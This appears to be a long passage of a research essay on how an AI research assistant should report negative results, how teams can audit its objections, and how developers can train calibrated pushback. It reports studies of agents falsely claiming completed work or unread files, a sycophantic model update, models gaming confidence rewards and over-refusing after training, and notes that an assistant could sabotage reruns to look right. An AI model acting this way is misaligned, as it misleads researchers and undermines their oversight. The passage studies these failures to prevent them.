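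*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 71 articles. Refutation texts improved the accuracy of readers' beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations more than other texts did, so the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of the people who read something else. An earlier analysis by Schroeder and Kucera found a similar advantage of 0.41. But results varied so much between studies that a new study could easily find no benefit.

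Some studies found that refutation texts had no benefit, or none that lasted. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students learned about as much from standard texts as from refutation texts, possibly because both explained the answer. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which refutation texts corrected teachers' misconceptions about education. The benefit disappeared within a month, and the texts did not make the teachers less willing to use methods based on the misconceptions.

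The assistant should probably explain why the idea failed. *Debunking myths in medical education* argues that supplying the correct fact is not enough, because learners need to understand the reasoning behind it and examine their own mistake. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for believing the false claim. A researcher who proposes an idea nearly always has such reasons, so the assistant should find out what they are and respond to them, instead of only repeating that the idea failed.

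Refutation texts address claims known to be false, and the penalty is not such a claim. If the assistant used the format here, it would have to invent an explanation for a failure nobody understands. When the cause is known, for example because the penalty reduced disagreement but accuracy still didn't rise, the assistant should state that cause. Otherwise it should list the plausible causes and say that nobody has checked them.

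### What the report should contain

A report on a negative result needs nine things:

1. The exact claim that the test addressed. A failure of one penalty shouldn't turn into a failure of "consistency training".
2. The conditions, such as the model, the data and the weight.
3. The sample size or, in machine learning, the number of seeds and test questions.
4. The smallest effect that the test could have detected.
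5. The result of a positive control, or a statement that there was none.
6. Other explanations for the result, such as a bug.
7. The chance that the proposal will work, before and after taking the result into account.
8. The differences between the old test and the new proposal. Most of the arguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected were about such differences, so readers will probably raise them anyway.
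9. What evidence would reopen the question.

The smallest detectable effect is the one people most often leave out, and it is easy to estimate. For a test with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power,

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of two points on the bell curve, 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the estimate to be significant four times in five. The colleague's comparison had a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more, much larger than the half-point effect the researcher cares about.

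### Two reports on the same run

The assistant could send the researcher this:

> This was tried and does not work.

Or it could send this, which covers all nine items in under 150 words:

> Eight months ago, a colleague tested nearly the same penalty, at weight 0.1, and found no gain in accuracy, but the test was too weak to be much evidence either way. The model was a tenth the size of yours and got 71.3% of 2,000 questions right with the penalty and 71.4% without it, with one seed each. The test could reliably detect only gains above about 4 points, and you want half a point. It had no positive control, and the log doesn't show whether disagreement fell, so a bug, the weight or the model's size could explain the result. I think there's a 29% chance the penalty will help your model, down from 30% before I read the log. I would raise that estimate if your model often gets a question right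 in only one of two wordings, or if a short pilot on it showed a gain.

With the short report, the researcher can only believe the assistant or ignore it. If she believes it, she gives up an idea that has a 55% chance of working, given her notes on the 200 questions. In the earlier example, a full run costs $5,000 and a working penalty is worth $50,000, so giving up the idea costs the team $22,500 on average.

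With the longer report, she can compare the old set-up with her own. She can see from the claim and the conditions that her colleague tried only one weight on a much smaller model, so she may decide to try several weights. She can also see from the single seed and the 4-point limit that the test would almost certainly have missed the gain she is hoping for. The old run therefore doesn't show that the idea failed, so she no longer has to explain a failure.

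The missing positive control and the list of other explanations give her something to do before she pays for a new run, such as asking the assistant to look for a bug in the old one. (The next section covers access to the code and logs.)

The two probabilities show her how little the old run changed the assistant's mind. She can also disagree with one part of the estimate without rejecting the rest. If she thinks the initial 30% was too low, she can start from 50%, and the same evidence lowers it only to about 49%.

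She learns from the last sentence which evidence would change the estimate, and she already has some of it in her notes. If she had read only the short report, she might never have thought to mention those notes.

The longer report also helps anyone who finds it in the log a year later, because it makes clear that there was only one run and that it was weak.

### Tone and length

The assistant should be direct about the evidence without judging the person, as in "That test was too small to detect the gain you want." "You should have checked the log" may be true, but she learns nothing about the penalty from it and has a reason to defend herself. The assistant should also avoid judging the colleague, who may have been doing a quick check that was never meant to be conclusive.

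Excessive politeness can hide an objection, and careful wording may not make bad news welcome anyway. Refutation texts corrected readers' beliefs, but in the few studies that Danielson and colleagues found on attitudes and emotions, the texts had no significant effect on either.

Caveats can hide the verdict just as praise can, for example if the report opens with a paragraph on how random seeds affect training and another on the limits of small models. The assistant should therefore state the verdict first, and the verdict should be accurate even if the researcher reads nothing else. "An earlier test found no gain" would be misleading, because it leaves out that the test was too weak to detect one.

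The assistant should include a caveat in the message only if it could change what the researcher does next. The old model's size belongs there because it might be why the penalty didn't help. The software version her colleague used can probably go in the log instead, unless it had a known bug. If she is too busy to read the full report, the assistant can send the first sentence and the estimate, with a link to the rest.

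How much the assistant hedges should also depend on the evidence. If the log held fifty careful runs on models of the same size, and together they ruled out a gain of half a point, the assistant should open with "Fifty runs rule out the gain you want, and I would drop this idea." If it attaches the same cautious paragraph to every negative result, those fifty runs will look no stronger than the colleague's single run, and the researcher will learn to skip the paragraph.

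## How can people check the assistant's refutations and keep their own understanding?

Even a careful report can be wrong about an idea. If the researcher drops her proposed penalty because of a mistaken report, the mistake stays hidden because nobody runs the test that could expose it. The team can check the assistant's objections only on proposals that people ran anyway, and people don't choose those at random.

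Suppose the assistant objects to 100 proposals, of which 20 would work, so 20% of its objections are wrong. The researchers run 20 of the proposals anyway and drop the other 80. If they are good at telling which objections to ignore, 10 of their 20 may work, and the assistant will seem to be wrong 50% of the time. If they are merely stubborn and only one works, it will seem to be wrong 5% of the time, and nobody will know that the dropped proposals included 19 good ones.

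### Running some of the rejected proposals anyway

The team can correct this by drawing some of the dropped proposals at random and running them. Suppose a share w of all the dropped proposals would work. If the team runs n of them, the chance that every one fails is (1 − w)ⁿ. The largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − w)ⁿ = 0.05, so w = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

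For ten runs without a success, w is 26%. If more than 26% of the objections had been wrong, ten random draws would have had at least a 95% chance of including a good idea. The table uses the earlier example's cost of $5,000 per full run.

| Dropped proposals run, all of which fail | Share of objections that could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $50,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $150,000 |
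| 60 | 5% | $300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | $1,500,000 |

A single success among 30 would raise the limit from 10% to about 15%.

Checking the assistant this way is expensive, but each run may also reveal an idea worth $50,000. The runs pay for themselves if at least one in ten dropped proposals works. After 30 failures in a row, the team can be fairly sure that fewer than one in ten work, and that dropping such proposals saves more money than it loses.

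Pilots make the check much cheaper. In the earlier example, a $300 pilot came out positive for 80% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't. If the team pilots 36 dropped proposals, does a full run of each one that comes out positive, and confirms none of them, it reaches the same 10% limit for about $29,000. If the pilots use a small model and detect only 38% of the ideas that would work on the large model, the team needs 78 pilots, and the total rises to about $62,000.

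Checking is harder for small teams because they collect results slowly. A team that drops 60 proposals a year and runs one in five of them anyway gets 12 results a year, so 30 results take two and a half years. By then it will probably have replaced the assistant's model several times. Ten such teams could pool their results and have 30 within three months, though the pooled figure may not hold for a team whose work is unusual.

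A program should make the draw after the assistant has recorded its objection, so that the assistant can't take more care over the objections it expects someone to test. Someone other than the assistant should then run the experiment, because the assistant could make itself look right by tuning the idea badly. The estimate won't cover proposals that are too dangerous or expensive to include in the draw.

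Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest random rechecks for the similar problem of deciding whether people or agents are better at comparing a Lean statement with the claim it should express. Rechecking a random sample of each group's comparisons would show how often each group is wrong.

### What an audit trail should contain

A random run can show that an objection was wrong, but it often won't show why. For that, people need an audit trail, a record that lets someone else retrace how the assistant reached its verdict. It should include:

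- the exact passage the assistant relied on in each source, so that a reader can check in a minute whether "performs poorly" referred to the same method
- the searches it ran and the files it opened, because "nobody has made this work" is only as reliable as the search behind it
- the code, settings and saved models
- the data, or the exact version of a public dataset
- a log of every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the reason for stopping

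SCORE, the credibility programme described earlier, shows how much the code and data matter. Besides replicating studies, it tested reproducibility by repeating the same analyses on the same data. The Center for Open Science reports that the data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. SCORE at least approximately reproduced 74% of the 143 papers it tested. The rate was 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. For precise reproduction, these two rates were 77% and 11%.

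Authors who share their files may also be more careful, so sharing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But when a rebuilt analysis gives a different answer, it is hard to tell whether the original or the rebuilt version is wrong. The researcher would face the same problem if she rewrote her colleague's penalty from the two-line note and got a gain. Even much longer descriptions often leave out too much. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5% of them.

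Reproducing a result shows only that the numbers follow from the code and the data, so it won't reveal a bug that both runs share.

Agents need the log too. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to find a better method than the ones that remained. After studying more than 35 runs, they concluded that agents lacked a reliable record of what they had tried, what had failed and what was still open. Summaries of long sessions, which agents use to save memory, tended to lose important details. One agent started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

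Another of their runs shows how a false refutation can enter a record. The researchers told an agent the main idea of the method they had removed, which the original paper had shown to work. The method trains a system partly on artificial data, but the agent's program never produced any. The agent scored about 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method. If the log had contained only the score, the next assistant to read it might have concluded that the method had failed. The full log listed zero pieces of artificial data at every checkpoint, so readers could see that the agent had never tested the method.

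The main agent in these tests ran on GPT-5, which is now old, and newer models may keep better track of their runs. But the safest log is one that a program writes during each run, because it doesn't depend on any model's memory.

Over time, these logs become a record of failures that the whole team can search. The record should distinguish ideas that failed a test from runs that crashed and ideas that someone dropped without testing. It should describe what each method does as well as give its name, since the next person may search for "same answer to reworded questions" rather than "consistency penalty". It should also link each refutation to the runs it relies on, so that if someone finds a bug in the colleague's code, the team can find every objection that cited the colleague's run.

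### Why the assistant's own summary is not enough

Reading the assistant's closing message would be quicker. It usually describes what the assistant did and whether it finished. In *FrontierChallenge*, Su, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how far people can trust such messages. They gave 12 models 97 scientific tasks, such as measuring from microscope images how quickly cells close a wound. A run passed only if it met every requirement for its files, figures and numbers.

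Ten of the models worked in the agent program Claude Code, for a total of 970 runs. The researchers searched the final messages for words claiming completion and found them in 641 of the 849 failed runs (75.5%) and about 109 of the 121 runs that passed (90.1%). So about 14.5% of the roughly 750 runs with such a claim had passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs. A reader could therefore learn almost nothing from the claim about whether a run had passed.

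The bar for passing was high. The systems' average scores ranged from 67.5 to 87.9 out of 100, so many failed runs had done most of the work. A search for words also can't distinguish a sweeping claim from a modest one. But a nearly complete experiment can still prove nothing, for example if it lacks only the run without the penalty.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) found a somewhat larger difference in programming tasks. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed, compared with 73% of those they passed. In many of the failures, the agent had seen evidence of the defect but explained it away or stopped anyway. Agents that succeeded on the same steps had more often checked their work against something independent of their own expectations.

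An assistant's claims about what it has read are just as unreliable, which matters when it says it has searched the literature. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files short enough for each model to read in full. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and its report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. In about half of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another quarter it didn't mention the unread files.

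The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. Having agents delegate part of the work to other agents got more of the files read, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

The same problem occurs in research tasks, where *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 runs by eight models. Newer models may be more honest about their work, as GPT-6 Astra mostly was in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Most of the errors in these studies overstate success, but such errors can also create false refutations. For example, "I ran all the tests and found no gain" is misleading if half the tests never ran.

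### Who should check the trail?

A program can do some of the checking. Smyth and colleagues checked what an agent had read by comparing its report with the record of the commands it had run. A team can use the same method to check whether the assistant opened a paper it cites, whether a run finished, and whether the number in the report matches the log.

Other questions need judgment, such as whether the test was fair. Gusev and Bernal Neira review several studies of how well models and people do this kind of work. Automated checkers that could read the logs caught nearly all the planted failed runs, but fewer of the mismatches between a paper and its code. Nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that their votes gave about as much information as two independent votes. In controlled trials, human peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses inserted into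 manuscripts.

A team can also conclude less from a random sample if its checkers miss some faults. Suppose someone reads the trails of 30 randomly chosen refutations and finds nothing wrong. If they would have noticed every fault, at most 10% of all the refutations are likely to be faulty. If they would have noticed only one fault in three, that limit rises to about 29%.

False claims of refutation could also steer research on purpose, which is a further reason to audit.

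### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Most people won't read a full audit trail and will judge a refutation by its explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people can judge AI answers this way. They showed 125 high-school graduates AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

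| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But their figures suggest that seeing the written reasoning helped about as much. By the d′ measure used earlier for models, people who saw the reasoning scored 0.57, those who saw both sides scored 0.54, and those who saw only the answer scored 0.16. The main difference was that people who saw both sides were more cautious than those who saw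 the reasoning.

The share of wrong answers accepted fell from 54.2% to 46.9%, but with only 25 people in each group, that drop could easily be chance. Still, caution is useful when a wrong refutation could lead someone to abandon a good idea, which is another reason for the assistant to include the best case against its own verdict.

Seeing the evidence may help more than any explanation. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Two documents that the AI had relied on were a click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time.

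People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates. But only 55% to 57% of people who saw an explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't see one. A clear explanation may therefore make a person less inclined to check it.

Everyone in the study had access to the documents, so the results don't show how much worse people would have done without them. They still suggest that the assistant should include the colleague's log entry in the message, not just link to it. Explanations can also direct attention to the evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching (changing to the better answer) by 12%.

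### Does relying on an assistant weaken judgment?

A person who can no longer judge ideas without the assistant can't check the assistant's judgments. The most worrying evidence of this kind of skill loss comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after that change. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and 22.4% after it.

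The study covered 1,443 procedures, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, so a change in season or in the kinds of patients might explain it. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skills in this way.

Experiments on learning with AI help give mixed results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse after the help was removed. They may already have been weaker at puzzles, so this comparison can't prove that the help harmed them. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) randomly assigned learners to have an assistant or not, and found that access did not significantly lower their later test scores. The assistant gave a complete solution only on request, and fewer than 40% of the learners who had it without added feedback or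 rewards ever requested one. Feedback that prompted learners to think about how they were using the assistant led them to hand over less of the work.

Both studies suggest that the harm depends on how much thinking people hand over. Researchers can hand over a large part of it by deferring to the assistant's objections, because deciding which ideas are worth trying is one of a researcher's main skills. A researcher who drops every idea the assistant objects to also loses the practice she would have gained from failed experiments.

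### Illusions of understanding

She may not notice the loss. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions, each of which the assistant's refutations could cause.

An illusion of explanatory depth is the belief that one understands something better than one does. The researcher might repeat the assistant's explanation that small models can't benefit from consistency and feel that she understands it, but be unable to say what should happen in a model twice the size. An illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that one has considered every possibility, rather than only those the AI can handle. After the assistant has rejected 40 ideas, the team may think it has covered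 the field, even if all 40 were easy to test on small models. An illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI has no point of view. A result of "no gain" sounds neutral, but it depends on how somebody chose the weight, the test questions and the moment to stop.

Messeri and Crockett's paper argues from psychology and philosophy, and it doesn't measure how common these illusions are among scientists who use AI. Another objection is that scientists have always relied on results they couldn't check themselves. The researcher would have trusted her colleague's log entry without any AI. But she could also have asked the colleague what "no gain" meant, and relying on others does little harm as long as she knows which parts she hasn't checked herself.

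### Practices that keep people able to disagree

Some institutions have begun to test understanding directly. Under experimental rules for 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires an author of each paper to explain the work on video. Authors may still use AI, but the programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

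When a researcher is dropping an idea because of the assistant's refutation, her team can ask her to explain why to a colleague. If she can answer only by going back to the assistant's report, she has taken the refutation on trust. This is a better check than a recorded video explanation, because an author can read from a script that an AI wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with a question. Still, a video takes little time to make, and preparing it may reveal a gap that the author hadn't noticed.

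Predicting the result before seeing it is harder to fake. Warren and colleagues describe a version of this called cognitive forcing, in which people must make their own prediction before the system reveals its output. Before the assistant shows her the log entry, the researcher could take a minute to write down how likely she thinks the penalty is to work and how much it might add. This also prompts her to think of her 200 questions before she reads an argument against her idea.

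People can become attached to their predictions, though. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion differed from their choice, they switched only about half the time if the AI was right, and about a third of the time if it was wrong. So predicting first doesn't guarantee that someone will recognise a good objection.

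Warren and colleagues also describe "evaluative AI", which gives the evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. This leaves the judgment to the researcher, but it takes her longer, and she may want to know what the assistant thinks. The assistant could show her the evidence first and its own estimate afterwards.

To test whether a researcher understands a refutation, the team can change the experiment and ask her to predict the result. For example, if the assistant says that a penalty failed because its weight was too low to reduce disagreement, she should predict that disagreement will fall at a higher weight. A short run can then test both her prediction and the assistant's explanation.

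Nobody has time to do all this for every rejected idea, so a team can save it for expensive decisions and the proposals it draws at random. Before testing each randomly drawn proposal, the researcher and the assistant can both write down the chance that it will work. The results will show whose judgment is better, and the researcher will regain some of the practice she lost by dropping the idea.

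## How can well-calibrated pushback be trained and tested?

A team can use its records to learn how far to trust an assistant's objections, but only a developer can train the model to make better ones. Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good replies. In the last stages, the developer scores replies the model writes and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In preference training, the scores are based on people's choices between replies.

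### People often prefer an assistant that agrees

Preference training can teach a model to agree, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said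 the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It released the update because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how far approval and accuracy can diverge. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" one was told to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and change its position only for new evidence or a valid reason, which is close to the rule suggested earlier for a research assistant. Another had mild instructions to agree, a third had strong ones, and the baseline had no special instructions. They tested all four on standard questions and on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy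 questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas.

| Persona | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respect rating compared with objective | Satisfaction rating compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

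(The two accuracy columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The ratings use five-point scales.)

People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline. They became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the baseline, which may have been unpleasant. In a separate study, 198 people got feedback from one of the personas on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever persona helped.

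The people who gave the ratings were discussing opinions, so this doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The prompts also changed the personas' tone, so a warmer assistant that held its position just as firmly might have been rated higher. But satisfaction ratings would be a poor training signal, because a developer who relied on them would reject the most accurate persona and see no significant difference between the baseline and a persona that was right only 8.7% of the time under pressure.

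### Removing the ratings would not be enough

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) after each stage of training. On three measures of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

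One of the largest increases in agreement with users' opinions came during OLMo 3's final stage of training, which used reinforcement learning to reward verifiably correct answers. The model agreed with users 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this final stage. Evidently, rewarding correct answers to some questions doesn't stop a model from agreeing with users on others.

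*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours that other studies often combine. Models with only pretraining already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their earlier answer when a user objected without giving a reason. All the models with further training gave up their answers more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these models gave up answers they had strongly favoured about as often as answers they had barely favoured.

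Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that pretrained models abandoned many correct answers when challenged. The challenges included arguments and citations, which may explain the difference.

Ratings could still affect a model indirectly. OpenAI says its fine-tuning examples come from people or from existing models, so a new model can learn to agree by imitating an older one that learned to do so from ratings. Developers therefore need to check the examples as well as the ratings.

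### A test with four cells

A test of pushback has to catch both an assistant that always gives way and one that never does. It can do this by separately varying whether the old evidence refutes the proposal and whether the person then offers new evidence or only insists. The table shows how a well-calibrated assistant's estimate of how likely the penalty is to work should change in each case.

| What the log contains | The researcher offers new evidence | She only insists |
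|---|---|---|
| Fifty careful runs with no gain (refuted) | She shows that a bug switched off the penalty in all fifty: rises from about 1% to 30% | Stays at about 1% |
| One small run with no gain (not refuted) | She shares her notes on the 200 questions: rises from 29% to 55% | Stays at 29% |

The bug makes all fifty runs uninformative, so the estimate returns to the original 30%.

The developer can then calculate three scores:

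- Wrong objections: of the proposals that turn out to work, the share the assistant objected to.
- Missed objections: of the proposals that turn out to fail, the share it didn't object to.
- Selectivity: how often it changes its mind for new evidence, minus how often it does so for insistence alone.

He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, use nearly the same definition of selectivity. They compared two ways of adjusting the model Qwen3.5-9B. With the first, the model followed new information 58.2% of the time and unsupported pressure 30.8% of the time. With the second, it followed new information 60.2% of the time and unsupported pressure 6.0% of the time. The two methods would have scored about equally on a test that measured only how often the model followed new information, but their selectivity was about 27 and 54 points, respectively.

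Selectivity can also rise just because an assistant becomes less willing to withdraw objections. In the earlier example of an assistant that withdraws them too easily, a higher threshold alone would raise selectivity from 30 to 37 points without making the assistant any better at telling evidence from insistence. The developer should therefore report both rates as well as the difference. The developer also needs many test cases, because with 100 challenges of each kind the difference could be off by as much as 14 points either way.

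The test should record the assistant's estimate before and after each challenge. Suppose the assistant wrongly gives the penalty a 5% chance of working after one small run, then calls it promising because the researcher insists. If the penalty works, a test that checks only the final verdict will count this as a success. Yao and colleagues add that a model can change its answer less often because it started out more confident, so they compare models on answers with equal initial confidence.

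How models respond to evidence also depends on who supplies it. Ma and colleagues found that four models corrected their wrong answers 54% to 64% of the time after reading a reference note, but only 40% to 56% of the time when the same note was presented as the user's own view. Some challenges should only appear to offer evidence, for example by citing a study of a different method, so that a model can't pass by giving way whenever it sees a citation. The test should also let models write full replies, as *Room to Reconsider* recommends.

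### Where the right answers come from

To score objections, the developer needs to know which proposals work. That has to come from a later test with enough statistical power. The "no gain" in the colleague's log isn't sufficient, because that run would probably have missed a real gain.

Published results are plentiful, but a model may have read them during training. Wen and colleagues' system did worse on unpublished pairs of methods, though those may also have been harder. Safer sources are a laboratory's unpublished experiments, questions settled only after the assistant has recorded its answer, and the dropped proposals that are randomly chosen to be run, as described earlier.

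Even then, the answer can leak in through the test materials. Mule and colleagues removed results, method names and dates from their descriptions of ideas, and checked the test set by hand for any that remained. They also kept each idea entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, so that a model couldn't learn that an idea usually wins and then be tested on the same idea. If the assistant can search, the developer also needs to block anything published after the date of the proposal. The developer can also ask for a verdict with the log hidden. If the assistant does nearly as well without that evidence, it may be remembering the answer.

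The mix of proposals in the test matters too. If 30% of proposals work in daily use but half of those in the test do, an assistant that correctly says "30%" in daily use will look too pessimistic on the test. The developer should either give the test the same mix as in daily use or correct for the difference.

### Why honest confidence gets the best score

Suppose that proposals of a certain kind fail 70% of the time, and that the assistant gives each one a probability f of failing. Its average Brier score (the squared-error score introduced earlier, where lower is better) is

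0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²

The average penalty is about 0.27 for saying 95% and 0.21 for saying 70%. The last term is zero only when the assistant says exactly 70%, so overstating and understating its confidence both make the score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the developer used the plain difference instead of its square, the assistant would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Training on that score would teach the assistant to call every such proposal hopeless.

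Calibration alone isn't enough. If 70% of proposals fail, an assistant that gives every proposal a 70% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, but it tells a researcher nothing specific about hers. Its average Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. If another assistant can tell that half of the proposals have a 95% chance of failing and the other half a 45% chance, and reports those probabilities, its average score is about 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards an assistant for distinguishing between proposals as well as for reporting its probabilities honestly.

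### Fine-tuning on how ideas turned out

The simplest way to train a model to make better predictions is to show it many ideas along with their outcomes. The small model that Mule and colleagues trained this way beat GPT-5 on pairs of ideas similar to its training data. But on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, it scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5, which had no such training. (As in Wen and colleagues' test, guessing would have scored about 25%.) Developers therefore can't assume that what a model learns about one field will carry over to another.

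Mule and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train versions that gave reasons. The reward depended only on naming the right winner and using the right format, not on the quality of the reasons. One version stopped writing reasoning partway through training. When the team penalised short replies, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another began giving superficial reasons, such as calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. Both were right more than 70% of the time on the main test, but a researcher couldn't have used their explanations to check an objection.

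### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward for right answers alone also encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. RLCR, a method from researchers at MIT, adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its reward as

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. If a model is right 70% of the time, it earns 0.43 on average by claiming 95% confidence and 0.49 by claiming 70%.

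Not every proper scoring rule works here. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on its penalty. Under it, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and stated 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average, more than the 0 for the deliberate mistake. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models exploiting confidence rewards in similar ways on practical datasets.

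The gains from this kind of reward can be modest. *SanSi* (2026) compared it with supervised training on a model that chooses between options. In three pairs of runs, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.099 to 0.093, from 0.100 to 0.071, and from 0.079 to 0.064. Accuracy stayed at about 72%.

Training a model to predict experiments raises two problems. The first is cost, since 10,000 training examples at $300 a pilot would cost $3 million. The second is that the model would learn to predict pilot results rather than whether ideas work. In the earlier example, an idea with an 18% chance of working had a 23% chance of a positive pilot, so a model trained on the pilots would learn to predict 23%.

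The assistant can also affect which of its predictions get scored. If people drop the proposals it objects to, training never penalizes its wrong objections and could teach it to object whenever it is unsure. To prevent this, the developer has to include a random sample of dropped proposals in the training data.

### Training on good and bad persuasion

Neither method teaches an assistant how to respond when someone challenges it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models for this in four steps:

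1. Two models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, they write several alternative replies, so that the conversation branches like a tree.
2. Each reply earns a point if its answer is right, plus a point for every right answer further along its branches.
3. The researchers pair replies that respond to the same message but give different answers, and mark the one with more points as better.
4. They train a model to prefer the better replies, using equal numbers of cases where it should hold firm and cases where it should give way.

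They compared this with training on only one kind of case. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Someone argues against a right answer | Someone corrects a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only giving way | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only holding firm | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

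The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when a user just asked whether it was sure. After training on both kinds of case, its accuracy stayed at about 73%. The model trained only on holding firm did badly even on the cases it was trained on, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer.

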